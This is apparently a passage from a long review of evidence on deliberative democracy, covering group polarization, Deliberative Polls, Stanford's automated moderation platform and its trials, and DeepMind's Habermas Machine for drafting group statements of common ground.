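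In 2003, Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer reached a different conclusion after studying the citizens' jury on the Daintree road. The jurors' attitudes changed more during the early phase, when they were gathering information and reflecting on it, than during the formal discussion that followed. This was one small jury without random assignment, so it is weaker evidence than the Tanzanian experiment, but the two findings may be compatible. Psychologists have found that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgments. The jurors knew they would soon have to discuss the road with each other, so they may have taken the information more seriously than people who receive a leaflet and expect nothing further.

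Information and discussion can also correct each other's faults. The political scientists James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson found in 2003 that talking to people who had seen an issue framed differently could cancel the effect of the framing, but that discussion did not help when everyone had seen the same frame. If all the members of a group rely on the same chatbot for background, its framing could continue to influence them even if they discuss the issue well.

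Learning is one of the more consistent results of human deliberation. In a Danish Deliberative Poll on joining the euro in 2000, Vibeke Normann Andersen and Kasper Møller Hansen found that the 364 participants became better informed and better able to form a reasoned opinion. In America in One Room, some of the learning came later. At the end of the weekend, participants were no better at naming the parties that controlled the House and the Senate, but they had improved by the following July. The event had not covered those questions, so participants had apparently learned the answers on their own.

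### When discussion drives people apart

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long warned that deliberation can make opinions more extreme. His "law of group polarization" holds that group members usually end up further in the direction they were already leaning. Suppose three supporters of a policy start at 6, 7 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 and end at 8, 8 and 9, while three opponents in another room go from 2, 3 and 4 to 1, 2 and 2. Opinions have converged within each room, but the gap between the rooms' averages has grown from 4 points to almost 7.

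Sunstein gives two main reasons why discussion can push a group further in the direction it already leans. First, most of the arguments members can think of favor that side, so they mostly hear new reasons for what they already believe. Second, they compare themselves with the others and adjust their positions to stay in good standing. Sunstein (2000) adds that as agreement builds, members become reluctant to mention facts that contradict the group's view, which makes the discussion even more one-sided.

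Grönlund and Herne, with Maija Setälä, tested whether the rules of deliberation could prevent this. In 2012 they mailed a survey about immigration to 12,000 adults in the region of Turku, Finland, and a quarter replied. The researchers left out people with moderate views, invited the rest to volunteer, and randomly assigned volunteers to like-minded groups, mixed groups or a control group. The 207 people who attended formed ten groups that favored immigration, five that opposed it, and eleven with four people from each side. Every group received a short, balanced briefing and then talked for about four hours with a trained moderator present. The control group of 369 people filled in surveys at home.

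Like-minded opponents of immigration became more favorable to it, although the law of group polarization predicts that they would become more opposed. Opponents in mixed groups also became more favorable. Supporters in mixed groups did not change, while those in like-minded groups became slightly more favorable, especially if they had learned nothing during the day. Group polarization therefore appeared only among supporters, and only weakly. The result for opponents is less certain, because many dropped out at the last stage and those who came may have been unusually open to persuasion. Every group also had a briefing and a moderator, so the experiment cannot show what like-minded people would do without them.

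Results across the wider literature are much less favorable. *Deliberation and polarization* (2023), a systematic review by Didier Caluwaerts and colleagues, covers 80 published studies of how group discussion affects polarization. Discussion reduced polarization in 31 of them and increased it in 29. The rest found no effect or had no clear direction. Discussion reduced affective polarization, meaning dislike of the other side, more often than it reduced polarization of ideas. Affective polarization fell in 54% of the studies that measured it and rose in 25%, while polarization of ideas fell in 34% and rose in 42%.

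The even split comes partly from combining studies of very different activities. Some followed citizens' assemblies over several weekends, while 15 examined discussions lasting less than an hour. Definitions of polarization also varied. In some studies, it meant that a whole group moved towards one extreme, and in others that its members split into opposing camps. The results look less contradictory when the studies are sorted by how the discussions were organized. Where a row's percentages in the table add up to less than 100, the remaining studies had no conclusive result.

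| Type of discussion | Studies | Reduced polarization | Increased polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a facilitator | 46 | 52% | 24% |
| Without a facilitator | 25 | 16% | 56% |
| Diverse groups | 42 | 55% | 26% |
| Like-minded groups | 11 | 27% | 64% |
| Face to face | 51 | 41% | 31% |
| Online | 14 | 36% | 43% |

The contrast between discussions with and without a facilitator is striking, but it comes from counting studies, not from a single experiment. Studies with facilitators often had other features of deliberative design, such as diverse groups and balanced information. Academic discipline may matter too. Discussion reduced polarization in 59% of the political science studies, against 16% of those in social psychology. Political scientists may design better discussions, or the results each field expects may be easier to publish. The review also raises the possibility that facilitators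 reduce polarization partly by conveying what the researchers hope to see. If so, an AI facilitator could reduce polarization for the same bad reason.

### How much small groups converge

Because a national average can hide what happens within small groups, researchers pooled data from 21 Deliberative Polls to look for social pressure there. The polls took place in Britain, the United States, the European Union, China, Australia and Bulgaria, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. The researchers treated each group's opinions on each issue as a separate case, for a total of 2,601. They checked whether opinions within the group converged, whether the group's average moved towards the nearer extreme, and whether it moved towards the initial views of the men, the better educated or the better off.

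The three patterns were neither common nor strong, which suggests that people did not mainly follow the crowd or defer to their social superiors. The spread of opinion fell in about 60% of cases, but on a scale from 0 to 10 the standard deviation fell by an average of only 0.13. That is slightly less than if, in a typical group of twenty, one person moved from 2 to 3 and another from 10 to 9. The group's average moved towards the nearer extreme in only 45% of cases, and the typical movement was slightly towards the middle. Groups moved towards the initial opinions of their advantaged members a little less than half the time.

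The researchers called the fall in spread "homogenization", but their measure shows only convergence. Even this small convergence may overstate the effect of deliberation, because they did not subtract the narrowing that Goyal and colleagues found among people who answer the same survey twice without deliberating.

The spread of answers stayed the same even though people changed their minds. The average participant's answers moved by about 2 points out of 10, although some of that must be careless answering. The researchers see large individual changes with weak group patterns as a sign that people were weighing the merits. That is plausible, but random changes would also produce weak patterns, so the result is better evidence against strong social pressure than for good reasoning.

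Deliberative Polls discourage shows of hands and do not ask groups for a verdict, which may help explain why opinions converge so little in them. Some convergence is to be expected when a group's task is to reach agreement. The figure of 0.13 is therefore a suitable benchmark for an AI facilitator in an ordinary discussion, but not for an AI mediator that asks people to endorse a joint statement, which is more fairly compared with a human group given the same task.

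These results are compatible with the narrowing of the partisan gap in Dallas. The Dallas figure covers only proposals on which the parties were far apart, and it does not measure disagreement within each party.

### How firm each benefit is

The best-supported benefits of a well-run Deliberative Poll are that participants learn about the topic and change their opinions more than people who only answer surveys. However, most of the evidence is short-term. In the review of 80 studies, 71 reported effects measured immediately after the discussion. An AI system whose effects fade within a year may therefore do no worse than human deliberation when researchers compare the two after the same interval.

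Whether deliberation reduces polarization depends much more on its design. A reduction is reasonable to expect when a moderated, diverse group with balanced information discusses an issue on which the parties are far apart, but not in political discussion generally. Simply putting people in a group chat should not count as the treatment that worked in Dallas.

The evidence for better citizenship is weaker. Participants in America in One Room became more confident that their political opinions were worth hearing, and they were still more confident than the control group ten months later. Fishkin and colleagues also asked whether public officials care what people like the respondent think, but left this question out of their account of the civic awakening because they thought a long and bitter campaign would swamp any effect. The evidence on turnout is modest too. In October 2020, 91% of participants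 and 86% of the control group said they would vote for one of the two main candidates. The effect seemed largest among people in the middle of the policy scale, but their difference of 6.4 percentage points in the intention to vote was not statistically significant.

Gastil (2018), in *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation*, notes that the field has no integrated theory of which benefits more deliberation should bring, and that some reforms have backfired. Without such a theory, researchers can measure many civic virtues and emphasize whichever ones improve.

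These effects can be quite specific, as changes in trust show. Fishkin and colleagues reported that after a Deliberative Poll in Northern Ireland, Protestants and Catholics each saw the other community as more trustworthy and more open to reason. The participants had good grounds for that change because they had just spent a day talking with members of the other community. It does not follow that they will trust their government more, or that people who discuss politics with a machine will trust their opponents more.

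## Deliberative polls run by an automated moderator

The moderator is probably the easiest part of a Deliberative Poll to automate, because Fishkin's moderators do so little. Under their guidelines, they should not express opinions, correct false statements, bring in outside information or push the group towards consensus. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, explain how they built these guidelines into the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform. More than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025, usually in video groups of 8 to 15.

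### How the platform runs a discussion

Participants take 45-second speaking turns from a queue that the whole group can see, and can rejoin at the back after speaking. Anyone with an urgent point can interrupt for 15 seconds while the speaker's clock stops. The developers also tried a weighted queue, which shared the time slightly more equally, but found in early tests that people preferred the queue they could follow.

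The screen shows the current proposal's pro and con arguments, which the organizers have vetted. Any participant can call a vote to move on to the next proposal. The vote passes if more than half of those who respond agree, provided that at least two people do. If a proposal has ten minutes, the platform reminds the group after nine minutes and again after ten that it can vote to move on, and automatically ends the discussion after twelve.

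When nobody has spoken for 20 seconds, the platform prompts the whole group. It also privately prompts anyone who has been silent for about three minutes, which a human moderator in a room can hardly do. Since May 2022, some prompts have quoted the argument from the agenda that the group has discussed least. The platform randomly withholds some prompts so that researchers can measure their effect. But from February 2025 to February 2026, a fault kept the prompts off participants' screens while the logs recorded them as shown, so the logs from that period can't be used to measure the prompts' effect.

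The software flags a remark as uncivil if it contains a word from a set list or scores too high for toxicity. In 2020, the rest of the group could then cut the speaker off by majority vote. Now the result of the vote goes to a human supervisor, who can message, mute or remove the speaker. Most events also have observers and a help desk, so automated moderation still requires some staff, though far fewer than one moderator per group.

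The system uses machine learning for transcription, toxicity scoring and tracking arguments. The rest is timers, votes, recordings and texts that people wrote beforehand. The system does not write summaries or new questions during the discussion. Since April 2025, a language model has been able to merge the groups' questions for the expert panel, but only after the groups have finished talking.

Good results from this platform therefore do not show that a large language model would moderate equally well. A model that summarizes a discussion can misreport what someone said, which is not a risk with a timer. The platform is better used as a baseline for AI facilitators to beat. If groups do well with a speaking queue and a timer, a language model that talks to them has to add enough benefit to justify the risk of steering them.

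### The 2021 climate poll

In September 2021, the team behind America in One Room held an online Deliberative Poll on climate and energy with the automated moderator. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2025) reports on 962 participants in 104 small groups and a control group of 661 people. NORC drew both samples from the same national panel. As in Dallas, participants received a balanced briefing and questioned panels of experts.

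Participants changed their answers significantly on 66 of the 72 policy questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. That count compares participants only with their own earlier answers. Fishkin and colleagues also identified 27 questions on which at least 15% of each party's supporters had started at opposite ends of the scale. On 22 of these, participants' answers changed significantly compared with the control group's. Republican support for many proposals rose from around 35% to 55% or more, but most Republicans remained wary of a firm 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and gas. Democrats became more favorable to a new generation of nuclear power plants.

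This is strong evidence that opinions changed, but the 22 questions should not count as 22 separate findings. People's answers to the 27 questions were so closely related (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency, was 0.98) that they mostly reflect a single attitude to climate policy. The rule for selecting questions was also looser than in Dallas, where the majorities of the two parties also had to be on opposite sides. Only nine climate questions met both conditions. Fishkin and colleagues say their results hold for those nine but are noisier.

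Opinions in Dallas shifted both left and right, which made a slanted briefing an unlikely explanation. The climate results are weaker evidence against a slant, although Democrats' movement on nuclear power does count against a simple partisan one. An automated moderator that only displays vetted arguments cannot add its own slant. But if the agenda were slanted, every group would see the same slant, with no human moderator to soften it.

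Participants also became more worried about climate change and more likely to agree with factual statements about it, and those who changed most in these ways also changed their policy views the most. Fishkin and colleagues take this as evidence that identifiable reasons drove the changes in policy views. But participants answered all these questions in the same two surveys, so it is also possible that they reported more worry because they had come to favor a policy.

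The team surveyed both groups again in October 2022, shortly before the midterm elections. Participation had no strong direct effect on support for a Democratic Congress, but it strengthened the link between people's concern about climate and their preferred party. Among people who called climate their most important issue, participants were about 10% more likely than controls to want Democratic control, and among those who considered it unimportant, they were 23% less likely. The researchers found no such difference for crime or the state of democracy, which the event had not covered.

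Fishkin and colleagues conclude that automated deliberation can produce more "deliberative voters", who connect their votes to their considered views. However, people rated the importance of climate a year after the event, and the event may have changed their ratings. This weakens the comparison between participants and controls, because those who gave the same rating may have been different kinds of people to begin with.

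Some participants are also missing from the analysis. Gelauff and colleagues count 1,262 people whom the platform assigned to at least one room in this poll, but the results cover only 962. If people who disliked the event or the software were more likely to drop out, the results would make them look better than they were. In a Norwegian poll on the same platform, researchers reduced the problem of self-selection by comparing two groups that deliberated on different topics.

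The climate poll's main limitation is that it had no human-moderated groups. Its results resemble those from Dallas, but the topic, year and medium all differed. The poll therefore shows that a Deliberative Poll moderated by software can change opinions, but not how a human moderator would have done with the same people. A direct comparison is even more desirable because Siu, one of the researchers, is also a lead collaborator on the platform.

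### A randomized comparison in Finland

The Finnish Citizens' Parliament provided that comparison in November 2023. Herne and Grönlund report in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode* that the organizers invited a stratified random sample of 30,000 people and randomly assigned the 671 participants to three forms of the same event. According to slides from Sitra (2024), the Finnish innovation fund, 200 people met face to face and 234 met on Zoom, both with human moderators, while 237 used the Stanford platform. The same group of more than 20 moderators worked in both human-moderated arms.

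The participants discussed four citizens' initiatives, two on drug policy and two on the cost of fuel. Everyone received the same briefing and could question experts at three hearings, each with one neutral expert, one speaker in favor and one against. Participants completed three surveys before the discussions and one afterwards.

In all three arms, people learned about the topics, and their opinions moved in the same direction and became less polarized. Support rose for legalizing cannabis and for a trial of supervised drug injection rooms, while support for cheaper fuel generally fell. Herne and Grönlund found slight differences in how much people changed, but concluded that the mode of deliberation did not affect the outcomes overall.

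Comparing the two online arms isolates the effect of replacing a human moderator on Zoom with Stanford's software, and comparing the two human-moderated arms isolates the effect of moving online. In 2025, Nesta, a British innovation foundation, randomly assigned 280 people to in-person or online workshops on AI in public services, led by the same core team of facilitators. It found no evidence that meeting in person was better, which is consistent with the second comparison.

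The Finnish experiment is the best evidence that an automated moderator can replace a human one in a Deliberative Poll, but it is less informative about small differences between the two. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, the margin of error on the difference between two online arms of this size would be a little over half a point in either direction. It would be wider after allowing for the influence of group members on one another. The experiment could therefore miss a modest loss from automation.

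The experiment also had no unmoderated groups. The software may have moderated as well as the humans did, or the briefing and the experts may have accounted for most of the results, in which case any orderly discussion would have been enough. The second possibility would still be good news for anyone trying to run thousands of groups, but it would mean that the software contributed less.

A second randomized trial, held in Nepal in May 2025, suggests that the prompts, at least, may be unnecessary. Gelauff and colleagues report that the Finnish findings mostly held up there on an audio-only platform. Participants presumably received no prompts, because the trial took place during the year when prompts were not reaching the screen. The trial was a single 90-minute session, so it provides little evidence about whether quiet people would speak less over a whole weekend.

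The Finnish researchers (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues) published their full report on the event, *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*, in April 2024. In 2026, Gelauff and colleagues still listed the journal article on the comparison as under review. Stanford, the platform's home institution, helped organize the event and also took part in the research. Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, including Siu, wrote an earlier version of the paper.

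Formats that change opinions similarly may still differ in their effects on citizenship. In *The Influence of Deliberative Mini-Public Participation on the Development of Civic Virtues*, Backström, Grönlund and colleagues use the same three arms to study trust in politics, confidence in one's own political abilities, attitudes to democracy and the ability to see another person's perspective. They note that, even for deliberation in general, the evidence on such virtues is more mixed than the evidence on opinions. Gelauff and colleagues acknowledge that they have not managed to reproduce the camaraderie of coffee breaks and shared meals online. If those moments build trust between opponents, an online poll could change policy opinions as much as a face-to-face one but build less trust.

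### Opinion mixing in the Meta forums

The largest event on the platform through the end of 2025 was a Community Forum that Stanford ran with Meta in 2022. It covered bullying and harassment in the metaverse, Meta's planned virtual world, and took place in 32 countries and 19 languages. A smaller forum with Meta in 2023 covered generative AI and took place in four countries. Goyal and colleagues used both forums to test their measure of opinion mixing, and report that the organizers randomly assigned people to the treatment or control group. The table gives the median across each forum's survey questions, except in the first and last rows.

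| | 2022, participants | 2022, control group | 2023, participants | 2023, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Stance softening | 0.591 | 0.582 | 0.564 | 0.526 |
| Change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |

Participants changed rank more than the control group on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of the 44 in 2023. The effect is consistent but small. A tau of 0.296 means about 65 of every 100 pairs of people kept their order, and at 0.248 about 62 did. In both forums, deliberation reversed only two or three more pairs in every hundred than answering the survey twice did. Some of this difference may reflect people conforming to their own small groups, and a tau calculated across all participants cannot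 rule that out.

In 2022, variance in opinion fell by 4% among participants but by more in the control group, so the people who deliberated kept more of their disagreement. In 2023 the reverse was true. Deliberation also had much more varied effects than repeating the survey, bringing people closer on some questions and driving them apart on others.

Automated moderation evidently does not push every group towards the middle, at least on these topics. But the rules for virtual worlds are not a long-standing partisan dispute, and many people had probably never thought about them before. Based on Gelauff and colleagues' figures for the 2022 forum, the average person assigned to a room also spent only about 2.4 of the scheduled 5 hours there. The results therefore reflect less deliberation than was planned, and people who attended every session may have changed more.

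### Reasons, examples and new ideas

Goyal and colleagues could match what people said to particular survey questions for Shaping Our Future, but not for the Meta forums. Shaping Our Future was a 2021 event on the same platform in which 617 people from 38 American colleges and universities discussed electoral reform, climate jobs and economic policy. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored 6,232 statements for expressions of support, examples or anecdotes given as justification, and new ideas. The researchers then compared the scores with each group's average change of opinion.

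Groups' opinions moved in the direction of their members' statements. When the average statement was one point more supportive on a scale from 0 to 2, the group's average opinion rose by 1.6 points more on a scale from 0 to 10. This link was stronger in groups that justified their statements better, increasing to about 2.1 points where the average justification score was one point higher on its five-point scale. Novelty made no significant difference.

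People who said nothing about a proposal also moved with their group, by about 1.2 points. This makes it less likely that the result merely reflects people announcing opinions they had already changed, but does not rule it out, because people may stay silent when others have already made their point. The event had no control group, and nobody randomly varied the quality of the arguments, so the relationship may not be causal.

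Goyal and colleagues suggest that facilitators should encourage people to give reasons and evidence rather than press for new information, but their data do not firmly establish that contrast. The estimate for novelty is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 0.45, which nearly reaches the estimate of 0.47 for justification. The justification score also rewards anecdotes, so the finding may reflect vivid stories as much as good arguments.

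Opinion change would be the wrong target for a moderator even if the link were causal. The platform prompts groups about neglected arguments so that they hear all sides, whether or not anyone changes their mind. Software that learned which kinds of statement shift opinions most, and encouraged them, would be optimizing for persuasion instead of balance.

### Who would take part

Most of this evidence comes from people who had already agreed to deliberate. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) studied how mentioning AI affects people's willingness to take part. In February 2025 they showed 1,850 German adults short descriptions of tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarizing contributions or checking facts. Each person saw six of twelve tasks, with three randomly attributed to AI tools and three to humans.

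Respondents were interested in taking part in 47.4% of responses when humans did the task and 40.0% when AI did it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this difference the "AI penalty". Expectations of a good deliberation also fell, from 56.9% of responses to 47.5%. Of the 761 people who had little or no interest in at least one AI-run format, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

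The penalty was larger among people who saw AI as risky and smaller among those who saw benefits in it or attributed human qualities to it. General attitudes to technology made no difference. People were especially reluctant to let AI summarize contributions or organize arguments, but rated it about the same as humans for fact-checking. None of the twelve tasks involved running a speaking queue or keeping time. The penalty may therefore be smaller for a platform like Stanford's than for a language model that rewrites what people say. Calling the platform "AI-assisted" in an invitation could still deter some people.

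People who have used the platform seem to like it. In Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, Grönlund says that almost all the participants considered the event a success and that the form of discussion made little difference to their experience. In the climate poll, participants rated the automated platform at least as highly as participants in other projects had rated human moderators. These ratings do not contradict the German results, because the German respondents were judging a system they had never used, and people who dislike the idea of an automated moderator may never accept the invitation or may leave before the final survey.

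Interest expressed in a survey is also a poor guide to attendance. In Finland, about one in 45 people invited took part, whereas 40% of German responses expressed interest even with AI involved. Organizers can make up for lower numbers by sending more invitations, but the people who accept could still be unusually comfortable with AI. Balancing the sample by age, sex and education would not correct this, because the penalty depends on attitudes to AI.

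The bias would matter most when AI is the topic. According to Stanford CDDRL, the research center that houses Fishkin's lab, participants in one forum on the platform discussed whether chatbots should be designed to be human-like and whether people should be allowed to use them for romantic relationships. If the people most suspicious of AI stayed away from such an event, the results would overstate the public's enthusiasm for AI, however well the discussion went.

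Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest testing whether people accept a real invitation. Organizers could do this at little cost by telling a random half of invitees that software will moderate and the other half that a human will, then comparing who turns up. They would have to provide each group with the moderator it was promised. Asking everyone about their views on AI in the first survey would show whether skeptics were more likely to stay away.

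## An AI mediator that drafts statements of common ground

Committees, juries and many citizens' assemblies have to produce a joint text, unlike Deliberative Polls. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts such texts. Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas's idea that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe how they built the system and tested it on people across the United Kingdom.

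### From private opinions to a group statement

The system imitates what mediators call a caucus, in which the mediator meets each party privately before proposing something they might all accept. Groups of up to five people spend about 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person first has five minutes to write a private opinion, usually a short paragraph. A language model trained for the task then drafts 16 candidate group statements from all the opinions.

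A second, smaller model, called the reward model, predicts how each member would rank the candidates. Tessler and colleagues trained it on earlier participants' rankings, which they broke down into pairs of statements. The model gives each statement a score r for each person, and the difference between two scores determines how likely the person is to prefer statement A to statement B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

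If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is about 73%.

The system then runs a simulated election on the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that counts how many members prefer each statement in every pair. A statement that beats every other one head to head wins. If none does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares the strongest chains of victories. Tessler and colleagues chose this rule so that very similar drafts would not split the vote.

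The software repeats this process to get several winning drafts, and the real members rank them. The members then criticize the winner of this second election in writing, again privately. The models use the critiques to write revised statements, and the members rank those. Finally, each member chooses between the initial winner and the revised winner.

Tessler and colleagues report in their 2026 follow-up that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements people endorsed. The original system also outperformed a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model. Current models might well outperform the original system, but asking a chatbot to summarize a group's views still differs from the system's procedure.

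### The contest with human mediators

To compare the AI with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. They trained these mediators and promised them a generous bonus for every statement the group liked best. The other members saw one statement from the AI and one from the human mediator, and preferred the AI's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the AI's statements more strongly, even after the researchers controlled for length (the AI's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' 105).

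A separate panel of 155 raters found the AI's statements clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion than those of the human mediators. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The AI evidently wrote better than these mediators, but whether it was fairer is much less clear.

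The human mediators were ordinary participants who had just learned the task. A professional might have done better, especially if allowed to ask people what they meant. This comparison also left out the critique round for both the AI and the humans, so it covered only first drafts.

That omission matters because critiques made a large difference elsewhere. In three further cohorts, with 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether this was merely because they had put effort into the revision, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the critiques. People ranked that version's statements higher. A human mediator who could read the group's objections and revise the statement might therefore have made up much of the 12-point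 difference.

Tessler and colleagues see the AI's main advantage as speed and scale rather than superhuman skill at mediation, since it wrote a statement in seconds and the human mediators needed several minutes.

### Did groups become less divided?

For each question, participants rated their agreement with a position, such as "Taxes are too high", before and after the discussions. The group agreement index is the difference between the percentage of members on one side and the percentage on the other. The index is 60 points if 80% agree and 20% disagree, and zero if the group is evenly split.

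In the three main cohorts, the index rose by about eight points on average. In the first cohort, the share of discussions that ended with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves the index by 40 points, so an average rise of eight points is equivalent to one person joining the larger side in one of every five discussions. The index does not measure how strongly people hold their views, so a move from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" counts the same as a move from one extreme to the other.

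In a comparison group, 372 other people rated each other's written opinions instead of AI statements. Their index did not change, so the convergence in the main cohorts is unlikely to have come merely from reading other people's views or answering the same survey twice. Tessler and colleagues call this comparison "unmediated", but participants could not reply to one another and had no critique round. The experiment therefore does not show that AI mediation reduces division more than an ordinary discussion would.

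The effect may not depend on the AI either. In an exploratory analysis, views converged similarly in the rounds that the human mediator's statement had won. Perhaps considering a good joint statement brings people together, whoever drafts it.

Participants' own accounts are hard to interpret. In 60.3% of cases they said their view had not changed, and in 30.1% they said it had moved closer to the group's. Yet in two thirds of cases they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than what they had originally written. Many may have found that the statement expressed more fully what they already thought. Or they may have adopted the AI's wording without acquiring any new reasons, which would be homogenization. Asking people afterwards to explain their position in their own words would help distinguish these explanations.

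### The minority's share of the text

A mediator that maximizes endorsement could ignore the minority, since pleasing three people out of five is easier than pleasing all five. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues used a model that converts text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question they drew a line between a sentence that agreed with the position and one that disagreed, and measured where every opinion and group statement fell along it. They then estimated the weight w that the minority's opinions had in the group statement. In simplified form:

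statement = w × minority's opinion + (1 − w) × majority's opinion

The minority made up 29% of members on average. Its weight was also 0.29 in the initial statements and rose to 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority's opinion is at 10 on a line and the minority's is at 0, the statement moves from 7.1 to 6.4 after the critiques.

The participants themselves tended to move the other way, toward the majority. In discussions that began with a disagreement, the majority grew 29% to 32% of the time and the minority 20% to 26% of the time. Dissenters may have had a fair hearing and then found the majority's case stronger. A less flattering interpretation is that the concessions in the text made the majority's position easier to accept. The measure is too crude to show which is right, since the position of people's written opinions on the line explains only 41% of the variation in how they rated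 the question. The weights are also averages, so the minority could still have had no influence in some groups.

### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from a crowdsourcing website. To recruit a more representative sample, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that selects members of citizens' assemblies by lottery. The 200 people recruited matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in spring 2023, and all the groups discussed the same nine questions. The agreement index rose as it had in the main cohorts.

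On five of the nine questions, opinion also shifted in a consistent direction across the groups. The evidence is strong for the first two rows of the table and marginal for the rest.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
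| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit did not move. All the groups used the same AI, so it could have caused any shift they shared by steering them. Tessler and colleagues therefore tested whether groups moved further towards agreeing with a proposition when their AI statements favoured it more than the group's median opinion did. The relationship was positive but not statistically significant (coefficient 0.11, standard error 0.07), which they take as evidence against bias.

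This evidence is fairly weak. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.25, so a real effect is possible. The test also relies on differences between groups, so it would miss a slant that was equally strong in every group. It would also miss a statement that reported everyone's position accurately but gave one side better arguments.

### Which benefits the experiments measured

The assembly had no fact-finding phase and no experts, and the Habermas Machine does not check facts. If participants share a mistaken belief about how many people claim asylum, the group statement may repeat it. The experiments measured whether people endorsed the statements and how their opinions changed, but did not test whether they gained factual knowledge, which is one of the best-supported benefits of a Deliberative Poll. In surveys, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure, and they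 often said they had learned about the issue and about other views, though people can feel better informed without knowing more.

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra points out that the study also did not measure respect, trust or empathy between participants. Participants might have understood their opponents better, or they might merely have accepted a compromise on wording. Sætra doubts that a process in which people never address one another should be called deliberation. The participants in Dallas, by contrast, spent a weekend talking face to face and came away much warmer towards the other party.

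Tessler and colleagues accept in the follow-up that private mediation may reduce trust and reciprocity among participants, but argue that it also frees people from the wish to please others. They say that whether a good proposal needs those social bonds is an empirical question. They add that a system able to include thousands of people would benefit those who never get to attend a face-to-face event. To supply the missing information, they suggest expert testimony or an AI that answers factual questions.

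### Objections to the design

In their letter to *Science*, *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, Cohen and Kugelberg (2025) argue that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it was objective. That trust could rest on a misunderstanding, since people had chosen the ranking method and tuned the models. Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements. If they endorsed a statement partly because an algorithm wrote it, high endorsement would be poor evidence of common ground.

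Research on another subject suggests that people don't always see AI as neutral. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, participants judged a chatbot to be about half a standard deviation less neutral when researchers labeled it as AI than when they labeled it as human. Within the AI-label group, however, participants with more faith in machines saw the chatbot as more neutral and changed their beliefs more. Cohen and Kugelberg's concern may therefore apply to only some participants. Tessler and colleagues discuss the opposite danger, that people will reject a fair result because an algorithm produced it. They propose showing participants the reward model's predictions and letting them correct mistakes, which would also help with misplaced trust. A more direct test would show people identical group statements, randomly labeled as written by a human or an AI.

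Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects to the idea of democracy built into the system. Habermas thinks people should argue with a willingness to reach agreement, but he accepts that consensus may be unattainable and holds that every outcome should remain open to challenge. The Habermas Machine always produces a winning statement and has no way to report that the parties' positions are irreconcilable. Participants only write and rank, while the reasoning that links their opinions to the statement happens inside the software. Volpe, as summarized in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), similarly argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communication.

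Palomo Hernández also objects that a language model proposed the questions from examples the designers wrote, and that the designers then removed questions they thought likely to provoke offensive comments. This is a fair criticism of the experiments but not of the mediator, since participants could use the same system on their own questions, as Palomo Hernández concedes.

Tessler and colleagues answer the main objection by distinguishing common ground from consensus. A group statement can say that members agree on one point and disagree on another, and people may endorse it because they find the process fair. Tessler and colleagues also describe the outputs as proposals for people to revise or reject. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) likewise argues that such statements should guide further discussion rather than serve as binding decisions. These points answer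 the objection that the system treats its statements as final, but they only partly answer the objection about agreement. The 2024 system learned from people's preferences for statements, and people may not prefer a frank account of a deep disagreement, even if it is accurate.

According to Ball in *The New World*, *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (Nyhan and Titiunik, 2024), published alongside the original study, argues that preventing democratic erosion requires as much attention to institutions, electoral rules and the behavior of elites as to individual citizens. Even a perfect group statement has no effect if the government ignores it, and a party leader may gain more from division than from common ground. Tessler and colleagues leave open whether people would take part in good faith, and whether trust in the system would survive, if real political interests were at stake.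 Participants could, for example, exaggerate their opinions to pull the statement towards them.

### From five people to a thousand

The experiments used groups of no more than five people, although the argument for AI mediation depends on scale. Tessler and colleagues warn that maximizing endorsement in a large, diverse group could produce short, bland statements. People would also find it hard to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions had invented some of them.

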